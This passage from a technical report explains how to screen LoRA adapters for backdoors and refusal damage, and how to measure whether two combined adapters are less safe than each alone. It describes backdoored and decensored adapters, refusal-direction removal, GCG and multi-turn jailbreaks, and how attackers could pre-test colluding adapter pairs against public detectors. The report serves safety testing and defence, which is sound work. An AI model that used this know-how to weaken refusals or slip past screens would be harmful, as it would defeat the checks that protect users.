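The software then computes five statistics:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the norm, √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), which measures the overall size of the update
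- the concentration, σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …), which is the largest value's share of the total
- the entropy, −Σ πᵢ ln πᵢ, where πᵢ is each value's share of the total, which is highest when the values are equal
- the kurtosis of the entries in BA, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

The idea is that a backdoor links a trigger to a response, a simple job that one strong direction could do, whereas an ordinary skill needs many. Two invented rank-4 updates show how the statistics would differ:

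| Singular values | Norm | Concentration | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 5.3 | 0.63 | 1.07 |

Five statistics for four matrices give 20 numbers per adapter. The last step is to train a classifier on adapters already known to be clean or backdoored. The researchers used logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. For each base model, they used 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters to train the classifier and set the cut-off score. They then tested each of the three detectors on 50 new clean and 50 new backdoored adapters, and none made a mistake.

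The new backdoors closely resembled the old ones, with the same two kinds of trigger and the same range of poisoning rates, so the test shows that the detectors recognise new examples of known attacks. It does not rule out false alarms, since a detector that wrongly flagged 6% of clean adapters would still classify 50 clean adapters in a row correctly about one time in twenty. On a hub with 10,000 clean adapters, that error rate would mean 600 false alarms. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assumed that the attacker does not know about the detector, and leave open whether it would work against one who does.

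### Detectors that fail on other adapters

Studies differ on which statistics reveal a backdoor. The usual measure of a statistic's accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the three small models, the norm was the weakest single statistic, with an AUC of 0.57 to 0.61, while concentration reached 0.75 to 0.83. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, measures of concentration were close to guessing, while the variation in norm across the adapter's 196 updates had an AUC of 1.00.

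That perfect result came from 30 backdoored adapters and only four clean ones, and the lowest backdoored value was 1% above the highest clean value. On the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC fell to about 0.65, and 11 of 19 backdoored adapters scored below the highest clean one. The random seed used in training changed the statistic more than the backdoor did.

Changing the rank also made the detector less reliable. On the smaller model, with the cut-off set for rank 16, it missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A tester can read an adapter's rank from its configuration and use a separate cut-off for each rank, but this requires known clean adapters at every rank, and public adapters vary widely in rank.

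How an adapter is made can affect the result of a weight-based screen more than what the adapter does. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, studied 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. Some were trained on reversed preferences using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. A classifier separated these perfectly from healthy adapters. Paul then tested the classifier on adapters made by calculating a change and writing it directly into the matrices. The classifier rated every one of them healthier than every DPO adapter, an AUC of 0.00.

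Those calculated adapters made the model write gibberish, so anyone who ran the model would have noticed the problem. They still show a weakness in the classifier's perfect result. The healthy adapters came from ordinary fine-tuning and the harmful ones from DPO, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell the two training methods apart.

Paul also measured how often the adapters complied with harmful requests. Those trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6% on average, compared with 11.2% for healthy ones. Across 24 adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the harmful response rate, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. But adapters trained to prefer unhelpful answers also looked abnormal, and they complied with only 15.3%. So an abnormal update is a reason to test an adapter, but it doesn't show that the adapter is dangerous.

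### Working out what an adapter has learned

The direction of an update may reveal more than its size. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, from the UK AI Security Institute, uses each update's strongest output direction to identify what an image adapter was trained on, without generating any images. The researchers tested the method on 957 adapters trained on harmless stand-ins for abuse images. These covered seven kinds of subject, such as birds, textures and faces, and the average AUC was 0.976.

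Scaling an adapter up or down did not affect this method, because scaling changes an update's size but not its direction. The method still identified the age group an adapter produced with an AUC of 0.83 when the adapter produced it only after a trigger. However, each base model needs its own detector, and a willingness to answer harmful requests may not show up as clearly in an update's direction as the subject of a picture does.

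In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) used an AI reviewer to look for backdoors in the weight changes made by fine-tuning. A script summarised each weight change on one page, listing the words that the change affected most. The reviewer compared the page with a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. The base model was the very small Gemma 3 270M, and the main backdoor made it write code that contacted the wrong web address. Every address in the tasks ended in "test". A revealing row on one page showed that the weight change favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test".

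When fine-tuning had changed all the weights in the model's layers, the reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the backdoor, the reviewer flagged none of the 47, so its verdicts depended on that evidence. But it also flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, so the true detection rate for such adapters is probably below about 6%. The test covered only one summary page and one tiny model, and a better summary might work, but a tester can't assume that a method for whole models also works for adapters.

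### Short checks that run the model

Bulut had much more success after briefly running the model. A script gave the base model and the fine-tuned model the same six ordinary tasks and listed the words that fine-tuning had made more likely. From this list, the same AI reviewer flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger, presumably because the backdoor makes the wrong address slightly more likely even when the trigger is absent.

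*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, for the base model with and without the adapter. On Llama-3.1-8B, a clean adapter shifted this direction moderately and five backdoored adapters shifted it more.

The same measurement is also used for a repair. As the model writes, a software patch pushes the activity in its last eight layers back towards the base model's refusal direction. On three models with maths adapters, this reduced the average success rate of triggered attacks from 74–78% to 39–50%, which is still a serious danger. The patch took under 20 seconds to prepare. It was weaker against adapters trained to resist it, cutting the success rate by 22% on average, compared with 56% for ordinary backdoors.

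Both checks are done on a running model, so a tester could apply them with two or more adapters loaded. Bulut tested only one adapter at a time, as did Huo and colleagues.

### Measuring overlap with refusal

Ma and colleagues, whose SkillSafe-Bench tested merged models, also developed a score for damage to refusals in particular. They compare a chat model with a public copy whose refusals someone has removed. The difference between the two sets of weights shows which directions the removal changed. The overlap score of an update D is the share of it that lies in those directions:

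overlap = ‖PD‖² / ‖D‖²

Here P keeps only the part of D along the refusal directions, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. These directions matter for refusal. Removing just the strongest one from Qwen2.5-7B raised its harmful response rate from 20% to 64%, while its score on school maths stayed at about 80%.

The table shows updates merged into that Qwen model, which answered 20% of harmful requests before any merge.

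| Update | Overlap | Harmful response rate after merging (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed | 0.99 | 46 |
| Decensored by further training | 0.001 | 47 |
| Alpaca, general instructions | 0.034 | 28 |
| Programming | 0.001 | 24 |

The decensored model did as much damage as the one with its refusals removed, but its overlap was only about 0.001, the same as a programming adapter's. Adapters for maths, medicine, finance and law also had overlaps of about 0.001. An unrelated update would have an overlap of this size by chance. For example, eight directions out of 4,096 hold about 0.2% of a random update.

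The score of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the directions came from the same refusal-removed model. Ma and colleagues also examined six public models whose makers had removed refusals in a similar way, and the overlap scores barely predicted how dangerous each model was. The model that supplied the directions answered 63% of harmful requests, so running it by itself would have exposed it at once. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that running a model is a more sensitive test than the overlap score.

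Their repair, SubSafe-Merge, removes the overlapping part and merges D − PD instead of D. With the refusal-removed model, this lowered the harmful response rate from 46% to 18% on Qwen and from 31% to 18% on Llama, with almost no change in maths scores. On Mistral, the rate fell from 59% to 48%, the same as before merging. The repair could not remove damage in other directions. The repaired merge with the decensored model still answered 45% of harmful requests, and the one with Alpaca answered 29%.

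### Scoring the sum of two adapters

These studies trained and tested their detectors on one adapter or fine-tuned model at a time, so they included no examples of harm caused by combining adapters. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* lists stacked adapters among the cases it did not cover. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit for whole platforms that feeds random noise to an image model and records the model's internal activity. It puts adapter composition and model merging outside its scope, and points out that a LoRA adapter's capability depends on how people use it.

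An obvious extension is to add the updates first and score the total, c₁D₁ + c₂D₂. A limited search in early December 2026 found no one who had tried this for joint harm. The calculation is easy, because the sum of two rank-16 updates has a rank of at most 32. Interpreting the result is harder. Take the two invented updates from earlier and suppose that they act along entirely separate directions:

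| Update | Norm | Concentration | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even alone | 4.0 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Concentrated alone | 5.3 | 0.63 | 1.07 |
| Two even updates added | 5.7 | 0.13 | 2.08 |
| Even and concentrated added | 6.6 | 0.31 | 1.92 |

Adding a clean update to the concentrated one halves the concentration and raises the entropy above that of a single clean update. A detector trained on single adapters might therefore miss a backdoor in the sum that it would have caught in the separate adapter. It might also wrongly flag the sum of two clean adapters, because the sum has a larger norm than either adapter.

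A tester could train a new detector on summed adapters, but would need many examples of harmful and harmless pairs for each base model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 100 backdoored adapters to build each of their detectors. The largest set in *LoRango*'s partner-swapping tests had eight matched pairs, all for image models.

The overlap score has a different problem with sums, because it measures a share and ignores strength. Suppose each of two adapters has a part of size 1 unrelated to refusal and a part of size 0.2 that weakens refusal. The unrelated parts are at right angles, and the other parts point the same way:

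| What the user loads | Size of the part that weakens refusal | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 0.2 | 0.04/1.04 = 0.04 |
| One adapter at double strength | 0.4 | 0.16/4.16 = 0.04 |
| Both adapters | 0.4 | 0.16/2.16 = 0.07 |

Doubling one adapter's strength doubles the damage and leaves its overlap unchanged. A more useful number for combinations would be the size of the refusal part itself, ‖PD‖. For a plain sum with positive coefficients, it has a convenient limit:

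‖P(c₁D₁ + c₂D₂)‖ ≤ c₁‖PD₁‖ + c₂‖PD₂‖

Nobody has established how large this part can safely be. If a tester knew that limit, measuring each adapter separately would be enough to keep a pair within it. But the rule covers only the directions in P, which missed the decensored model entirely, and it doesn't account for how changes in one layer affect the next.

SubSafe-Merge is easier to apply to plain sums. Removing the refusal part from each update also removes it from their total, however many adapters the user adds. This also works if the software adds the A and B matrices separately, as long as the tester removes the refusal part from each B matrix. The B matrices determine the directions in which an update can change a layer's output, so the extra terms created by separate addition also stay outside the refusal directions.

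With a merged model, a tester may only be able to score the total weight change. A tester who has the original base model can find that total, apart from rounding, by subtracting the base weights from the merged weights, but usually can't separate it into the individual adapters.

### What a clean result rules out

A clean result is informative when the detector suits the base model and the adapter's rank, and the threat is one it has learned to recognise. If a share p of adapters is bad, and the detector flags a share s of bad adapters and f of clean ones, the chance that an unflagged adapter is bad is

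p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose that 1% of adapters carry a familiar kind of backdoor, and that the detector catches 94% of them and wrongly flags 6% of clean adapters. A clean result then lowers the chance that an adapter is backdoored from 1% to about 0.06%. If the detector can't recognise the kind of backdoor, it flags backdoored and clean adapters equally often, and a clean result leaves the chance at 1%.

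Nobody has measured s for harm that appears only when adapters are combined, so clean results for two separate adapters don't reduce the risk from loading both by any known amount. Clean results also don't show that the adapters suit the model. In *Audit Before You Merge*, two adapters made for other versions of Mistral passed the check on their norms, and the mismatch was visible only in the configuration.

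A tester with little time can use the scores to decide which adapters to run first. But it would be a mistake to skip every pair with clean scores, because an attacker who builds a colluding pair can check both files with any public detector before uploading them.

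## Measuring whether the combination is less safe than its parts

A tester can use the four runs described earlier to work out how much less safe two adapters are together than their separate results would suggest.

### Four runs

The tester puts the same harmful requests to the base model, the base model with adapter A, the base model with adapter B, and the base model with both. If h stands for the harmful response rate, the interaction effect is

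h(AB) − h(A) − h(B) + h(base)

The last term is needed because h(A) and h(B) both include harmful responses that the base model gives anyway, so subtracting both removes those responses twice. Medical researchers use the same sum to test whether two treatments together do more than their separate effects would suggest, as *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* explains.

Here is an invented example with 400 requests:

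| Model | Harmful responses | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 16 | 4% |
| With A | 24 | 6% |
| With B | 28 | 7% |
| With both | 124 | 31% |

Adapter A adds 2 percentage points to the base rate of 4%, and adapter B adds 3. If their effects simply added up, the model with both would answer 9% of the requests. It answers 31%, so the interaction effect is 22 points.

Another 400 requests would give slightly different rates. The usual measure of this chance variation is the standard error. A tester who treats the four sets of answers as independent samples would calculate it as

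√[(0.04 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.94 + 0.07 × 0.93 + 0.31 × 0.69) / 400] ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 points. The 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so the interaction effect is 22 points, give or take 6.

The four runs should differ only in their adapters, so the instructions to the model, the sampling settings and each adapter's coefficient have to stay the same. With image models, each picture should also start from the same random noise in all four runs, as in *LoRango*.

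If the model can reason before it answers, the tester should do all four runs with reasoning on and again with it off. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice. One measure was how often the model turned down money, access or influence that it didn't need. When 75% of the advice was harmful, this rate fell by about 1 point with reasoning on, which is within the noise, and by 30 points with reasoning off.

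The sum extends to three adapters. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) subtracts the separate effects of three prompt conditions from their joint effect. For adapters, the same calculation is h(ABC) − h(A) − h(B) − h(C) + 2h(base). A large result could come entirely from one of the three pairs, so the tester would also have to run each pair to find out.

### Comparing the answers request by request

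The margin of 6 points does not account for all four models receiving the same requests. Some requests are harder to refuse than others, whichever adapters are loaded, so the four results tend to be correlated. A paired analysis accounts for this. For each request, the tester scores each model's response 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise, then applies the interaction formula to the four scores. The average over all requests is the interaction effect.

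The invented example could have come from these answers:

| Number of requests | Base | With A | With B | With both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 88 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 276 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average score is 88/400, which is again 22 points. The standard error now depends only on how much the scores vary:

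√(0.22 × 0.78 / 400) ≈ 0.021

The margin shrinks from 6 points to 4 at no extra cost. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same approach for comparing two models.

A tester who words each request in several ways, or samples several answers to it, should average the results and count the request once. Kaplan used six wordings of most questions and counted each question once. Counting every wording separately would make the margin look smaller than it is.

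The smallest effect a test would detect four times out of five is about 2.8 standard errors, or 5.8 points in the example. Halving that takes four times as many requests. Kaplan's set of 35 HarmBench requests was only large enough to detect changes of at least 11 to 23 points, even in comparisons between two models. An interaction effect combines four rates, so measuring it with the same margin can take twice as many requests as measuring a simple difference.

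### Rates near 0% or 100%

Suppose the base model answers 50% of the requests and each adapter alone raises that to 80%. Adding the two 30-point increases to the base rate predicts 110%, which is impossible. Even if the model with both adapters answers every request, the interaction effect is −10 points, so the combination looks safer than expected. This can easily happen when the base model already answers many of the requests.

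When the models answer close to 0% of requests, a pair of adapters may have weakened the tendency to refuse without yet changing any of the answers. If none of the four models answers any of 400 requests, the formula gives an effect of zero with a margin of error of zero, although the true rates could be as high as about 0.75%. In simulations, *Robustness of statistical methods* found that when scores bunch at the end of a scale, measured differences shrink towards zero and margins of error narrow. The tester can therefore be wrongly confident that nothing has changed.

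The interaction effect can also be large when the adapters don't interfere with each other inside the model. In the earlier refusal-score example, the two adapters' effects add up exactly, yet the model answers the request only when both are loaded, so the interaction effect for that request is 100 points. A user can conclude from this that separate tests would have missed the danger, which is what they need to know, but can't identify the mechanism from it.

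Whether two adapters interact can depend on whether their effects are added or multiplied, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains. Suppose the rate of harmful responses is 1% for the base model, 4% with one adapter, 5% with the other and 20% with both. Adding the separate increases of 3 and 4 points to the base rate gives 8%, so the interaction effect is 12 points. There is no interaction if the effects are multiplied, because one adapter multiplies the base rate by 4, the other by 5, and both together by 20. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors* notes that guidelines suggest reporting both measures, and that the additive one is considered more useful for preventing disease. It is probably more useful for safety too, since it counts the extra harmful responses. Publishing all four rates lets readers do either calculation.

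### Controls

Two adapters usually change the weights more than one does, and that alone might weaken refusals. To check, the tester can run each adapter alone at a higher coefficient, chosen so that its update is as large as the sum of the two:

coefficient for A = ‖D_A + D_B‖ / ‖D_A‖

Here D_A and D_B are the two updates at the strength used in the pair, and ‖ ‖ is the norm. For two updates of equal size at right angles, the coefficient is √2, or about 1.4. If scaling adapter A by 1.4 also makes the model answer 30% of the requests, the size of the change is enough to explain the result. If the rate stays near 6%, B has an effect that scaling up A does not reproduce.

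The next control is to replace each adapter in turn with an unrelated one, preferably repeating the test with several substitutes. These should be ordinary adapters for the same base model, with updates of about the same size. If one adapter fails with every partner, the warning should be about that adapter rather than the pair.

Kaplan's results show how much it matters to compare against a harmless adapter. The unmodified Qwen model refused 87% of harmful requests, and with an adapter trained on harmful medical advice it refused 62%, a drop of 25 points. But with an adapter trained on correct advice it refused 79%, so only about 16 points of the drop seem due to the harmful content. All these figures are rough because they come from only 35 requests.

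A capability test helps the tester avoid mistaking a broken model for a safe one. Ma and colleagues report a maths score alongside their safety results for this reason. If the base model solves 70% of the maths problems and the model with both adapters solves 20%, a low rate of harmful responses is weak evidence that the combined model refuses harmful requests. The tester should also read a few dozen responses, since a model can keep its maths score after changes that ruin its ordinary conversation.

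Harmless requests show whether a model has become too cautious. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), a single edit to a model could both reduce harmful answers and increase refusals of harmless requests. All four models need to be tested on the same harmless requests, because results from different lists aren't comparable. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites work in which one model's refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58% across tests of over-caution.

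### Choosing the requests

A useful list contains requests that the base model usually refuses, some of them only narrowly. Several well-known lists have become too easy. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined results for the models on a public safety leaderboard. The average pass rate was between 92% and 94% on three of the leaderboard's four lists of harmful requests, and 67% on the fourth, HarmBench.

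HarmBench's difficulty makes it more informative, but its total score combines three kinds of request. About half of its 400 requests are direct, a quarter come with a longer scenario, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues found that scoring these groups separately predicted the models' responses better than any single score did. A pair of adapters could therefore make a model answer more direct requests and fewer copyright ones without changing the total score. Including the copyright requests can also make an effect look smaller. When Ma and colleagues left them out, the gap between plain and attacked requests on Qwen's maths merges grew from 17 to 25 points.

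Some lists are broader, such as SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of risk and was used in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). But 400 requests spread over that many categories would leave about nine in each, too few to draw conclusions about any one of them.

The tester should also save the exact requests and code, because two laboratories that name the same benchmark may have run different versions of it. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined the published code for 31 safety benchmarks and found that only 39% of it ran without changes.

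### Choosing and checking the judge

The choice of judging method can affect the measured harmful response rate more than the choice of requests. Khan and Hadfield-Menell took the requests and judging methods from five benchmarks and tried all 25 combinations on 13 models. On one set of requests, the average harmful response rate was 97% with one judging method and 12% with another, although the responses were identical. Changing the judging method moved the rate more than changing the requests did for 8 of the 13 models.

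Fine-tuned models were especially sensitive to these choices. One trained for finance moved over nine places in the ranking of 13, depending on the requests and the judging method. A model with an adapter is a fine-tuned model, so a second judging method is worthwhile when testing adapters. Agreement between the benchmarks also varied by type of harm. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.84 for fraud and 0.29 for privacy.

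Kaplan argues that a judge's errors largely cancel when the same judge rates a model before and after a change. For the interaction effect this is easy to work out. Suppose the judge correctly flags a share s of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. If s and f are the same for all four models, then

measured effect = (s − f) × true effect

A judge that flags 90% of harmful responses and 10% of harmless ones would reduce a true effect of 22 points to 17.6 points, but it could not create an effect where none exists.

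The trouble starts when the judge makes different errors on different models. In this invented example, the judge still flags 90% of harmful responses, but it wrongly flags more of the combined model's harmless ones:

| Model | True harmful rate | Harmless responses wrongly flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| With A | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| With B | 5% | 10% | 14% |
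| With both | 5% | 25% | 28% |

The measured interaction effect is 14 points and the true one is zero.

Adapters that change a model's style could plausibly cause this. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, people checked 500 of a judge's verdicts. The judge had wrongly flagged 43 responses as unsafe and missed only three unsafe ones. All 43 were clear refusals followed by harmless explanation, such as why the request was dangerous. Two adapters that together made a model wordier might produce many more such responses.

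*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for correcting a measured rate, which in the notation above is (measured rate − f)/(s − f). People estimate s and f by labelling a sample of responses, and the tester needs a labelled sample from each of the four models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models' answers to exam questions and found that applying one correction to both could lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. The labellers shouldn't know which model wrote each response, and they should see both responses that the judge passed and responses that it flagged.

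Adding more automatic judges is a poor substitute for checking against human labels. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that judges can agree with one another and still differ from people. In Ma and colleagues' check of 100 responses, HarmBench's classifier matched the human labels more closely on its own than when Llama Guard also had to agree.

### Running adaptive tests on all four models

In Ma and colleagues' merged models, a low rate of harmful answers to plain requests did not predict resistance to attack, so the four-run comparison also needs a version with an adaptive attacker. The attacker should put the same effort into each of the four models.

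The tester should also use more than one kind of attack, because the difference between two models can depend on the attack. Ma and colleagues repaired the same unsafe merge with two different methods. Under GCG, the automated search for added text, one repaired model failed 24% of the time and the other 36%. Under their template attack, the rates were 74% and 76%.

A judge also needs to see the whole conversation. One of their attacks built up to the request over several turns, and the unmerged Qwen model gave harmful answers to 10 of 50 requests. Only one of those answers came on the first turn, and a judge who saw only the last turn would have missed most of them.

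Attacks that try many times also collect the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, an attack that makes 20 independent tries at a request will appear to succeed 64% of the time even if the model never gives a harmful answer:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports this problem in practice. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate turned out to have the lowest after a correction for wrong flags. The paper also reports that four judges were right little more often than a coin flip, but this overstates the problem for ordinary tests, because its human labellers saw only responses that another judge had already flagged, which left out the obvious refusals. The figure is still relevant to attack results, because the flagged responses determine the success rate.

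### Harms that refusal tests miss

Nobody expects a model to refuse an ordinary programming task, so a refusal test can't show whether two adapters together make it write insecure code. The tester can instead give all four models the same tasks, check which programs work, and look for known security flaws in the working ones. The interaction formula applies as before, with h as the share of tasks that produce a working but insecure program. If the model with both adapters writes far fewer working programs, the tester should also report the share of working programs that are insecure.

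Measuring bias requires pairs of questions that differ in one detail, such as a job applicant's name. Here h can be the share of pairs for which the model's answers differ. The question format has to stay fixed because it can affect the scores. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which switching between multiple-choice and open questions moved safety scores by 5 to 20 points, including on a test of bias.

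Tests that use harmful requests can also miss bad advice. With reasoning off, Kaplan's Qwen model with the adapter trained only on harmful advice gave harmful answers to 54% of new medical questions, all ordinary ones that a patient might ask. In a preliminary run that covered seven kinds of misbehaviour, the overall score did not change, although some of the separate scores did. A tester should therefore calculate an interaction effect for each harm as well as for the average.

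WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. Epifantsev and colleagues found that two models almost never refused these questions, even ones they usually refused when the answer options were removed. WMDP can help show whether combining two adapters gives a model the dangerous knowledge from both, but not whether the model would share it with someone who asked.

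### Checking that the test can find a joint effect

A test may find no interaction effects because there are none or because it can't detect them. The tester can check whether it detects them by running it on a pair of adapters with a known joint effect, using a harmless marker behaviour in place of a harmful one.

The invented facts about married couples in *Position*, by Chen, Hoang and colleagues, would suit this well, as long as the training data includes worked examples of two-step questions. With both adapters active, the model should then usually answer correctly when asked where a person's spouse lives. Neither adapter contains both of the facts needed, so each should score close to zero alone, apart from lucky guesses. The tester counts each correct answer as a harmful response and calculates the interaction effect as usual. If the effect is small, the software may have activated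 only one adapter.

The tester can also create effects of known size by mixing some of these questions into the list of harmful requests. If 20 of 400 items are two-step questions and the pair answers 16 of them correctly, these answers add 4 percentage points to the interaction effect. Repeating this with different numbers of questions shows the smallest effect the test can detect.

The opposite check compares a model with itself. Kaplan sampled two sets of answers from each of 40 set-ups, so the true difference was zero. On the questions about self-interest, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

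Neither check shows that the judge can recognise harm, because a harmful response can take many forms, unlike the one right answer to a two-step question. Testing whether the judge recognises harm still requires the human labels.

### False alarms across many pairs

Twenty adapters make 190 pairs. If no pair has a real interaction effect and the tester uses the 5% level for each, chance alone will produce about 9 or 10 apparent effects:

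190 × 0.05 = 9.5

The false alarms may come in clusters. If adapter A happens to answer unusually few requests when tested alone, all 19 pairs that include it will look worse than they are. Rerunning A would expose the error faster than rerunning the 19 pairs.

Two standard corrections start from each pair's p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/190, or about 0.00026, the next below 0.05/189, and so on until one fails. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. With a standard error of 2.1 points, the most extreme pair would need an effect of about 7.6 points, compared with 4.1 for a single test. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the pairs it flags.

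Correcting for multiple comparisons can change the conclusion. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) tested eight interactions between translated parts of a prompt, and only one remained significant after Holm's correction. The correction also has to cover every comparison the tester made, as it does in *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models. Someone who tested 190 pairs at three strengths has made 570 comparisons, even if they publish the results for only one strength.

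For safety, a missed pair may do more harm than a false alarm. A sensible plan is to use a lenient threshold first, then test the flagged pairs again on new requests. If 9.5 false alarms were retested at the 5% level, about 0.5 would remain on average, and applying Holm's method to the second round would reduce this further. The second estimate is also the better one to report, because chance tends to inflate the first estimates of pairs chosen for their large effects. In Kaplan's preliminary run, one measure fell by about 18 points, but on new questions it fell by 12.

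For each pair that passes, the tester should report how large an effect could still be present. For example, if the measured effect is 1 point with a margin of error of 4 points, the true effect could be as large as 5 points.

### Questions to ask about someone else's test

- Do the results include the harmful response rates of all four models on the same requests, with a margin for the interaction effect?
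- Did the testers combine the adapters as users do, and confirm that both were active?
- What happened when they used one adapter at greater strength, or gave it a different partner?
- Could the combined model still do ordinary tasks and answer harmless requests?
- Did people check the judge's verdicts on all four models without knowing which was which?
- Did each model face the same attacks, with the same effort?
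- Did the test find a joint effect that the testers knew was there?
- How many pairs and settings did they try, and did the worst results hold up on new requests?

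## How many combinations to test and how much computing it takes

Testing every pair of adapters takes little computing for a small collection but a lot for a large one, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of adapters. A collection of n adapters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples.

| Adapters | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
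| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

The last row is realistic, since Liu and colleagues collected 958 Llama adapters, which make 458,403 pairs. Testing in pairs, as the Cloud Security Alliance advises, would still miss any harm that occurs only when three adapters are combined. Calculating interaction effects also requires running the base model and each adapter alone, which adds only 21 runs for 20 adapters.

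### The computing for one combination

For each token (a word or part of one), a language model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. Suppose a static test has 400 requests, each with 200 tokens of text and formatting and a response of 256 tokens:

400 × 456 × 1.6 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁵ operations

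A graphics processor (GPU) that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the rated 16-bit peak of Nvidia's H100, would finish the computation in 7 seconds.

GCG, the automated search for text that breaks a model's refusals, needs far more. At each step it tries many small changes to the added text and keeps the best. With 50 requests, 100 steps, and 512 candidates of 100 tokens at each step, the search takes

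50 × 100 × 512 × 100 × 1.6 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations

or nearly 3 hours, about 1,400 times as long as the static test.

For 190 pairs, the static test would take under half an hour on one GPU and the adaptive test about 540 hours. For 499,500 pairs, the static test alone would take about 1,000 GPU-hours and the adaptive test 1.4 million. These are lower limits because they exclude time spent loading the adapters, judging the responses and waiting for data.

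### How long real runs take

Ma and colleagues report that GCG took about 3.5 minutes per request, or 3 hours per model for 50 requests at 100 steps each. This matches the estimate only by coincidence, because they tried just 128 candidates at each step. By the arithmetic above, that should have taken 43 minutes. Their run took about four times as long, though their hardware may explain some of the difference. At the same pace, 512 candidates would take nearly 12 hours per model, and 128 candidates over 500 steps would take about 15 hours.

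Their static tests took "minutes" per model. Judging accounts for part of the extra time. HarmBench's classifier has 13 billion parameters and Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion, so running both on every exchange takes 2.6 times as many operations as generating it, which raises the time from 7 seconds to about 26.

How the software groups the requests matters more. To write each token, a GPU has to read all 16 gigabytes of the model's weights from memory, which takes an H100 about 5 milliseconds. Reading the weights takes about 8 minutes in total if the software handles the 400 requests one after another, but little more than a second if it handles them all together, because they share each reading. *Audit Before You Merge* reports that checking a merged model on 50 maths problems took about 3 minutes on an older card. At that pace, 400 requests would take 24 minutes.

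| Basis for the estimate | One static test | 190 pairs | 499,500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic alone | 7 seconds | 23 minutes | 1,000 hours |
| With two judges | 26 seconds | 1.4 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Three minutes per test | 3 minutes | 9.5 hours | 25,000 hours |
| Pace of the older card | 24 minutes | 76 hours | 200,000 hours |

Three minutes is a reasonable planning figure, though a well-run test could be faster. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists a record of 12,934 tokens a second per GPU on Llama 2 70B. At that speed, the 400 responses would take 8 seconds on a model almost nine times as large. Reaching a record speed requires carefully tuned software and a long queue of requests, so it isn't a good basis for planning. Updating the software helps a little. Lambda, a cloud company, ran Llama 3.1 8B up to 9% faster than the best earlier results on identical hardware.

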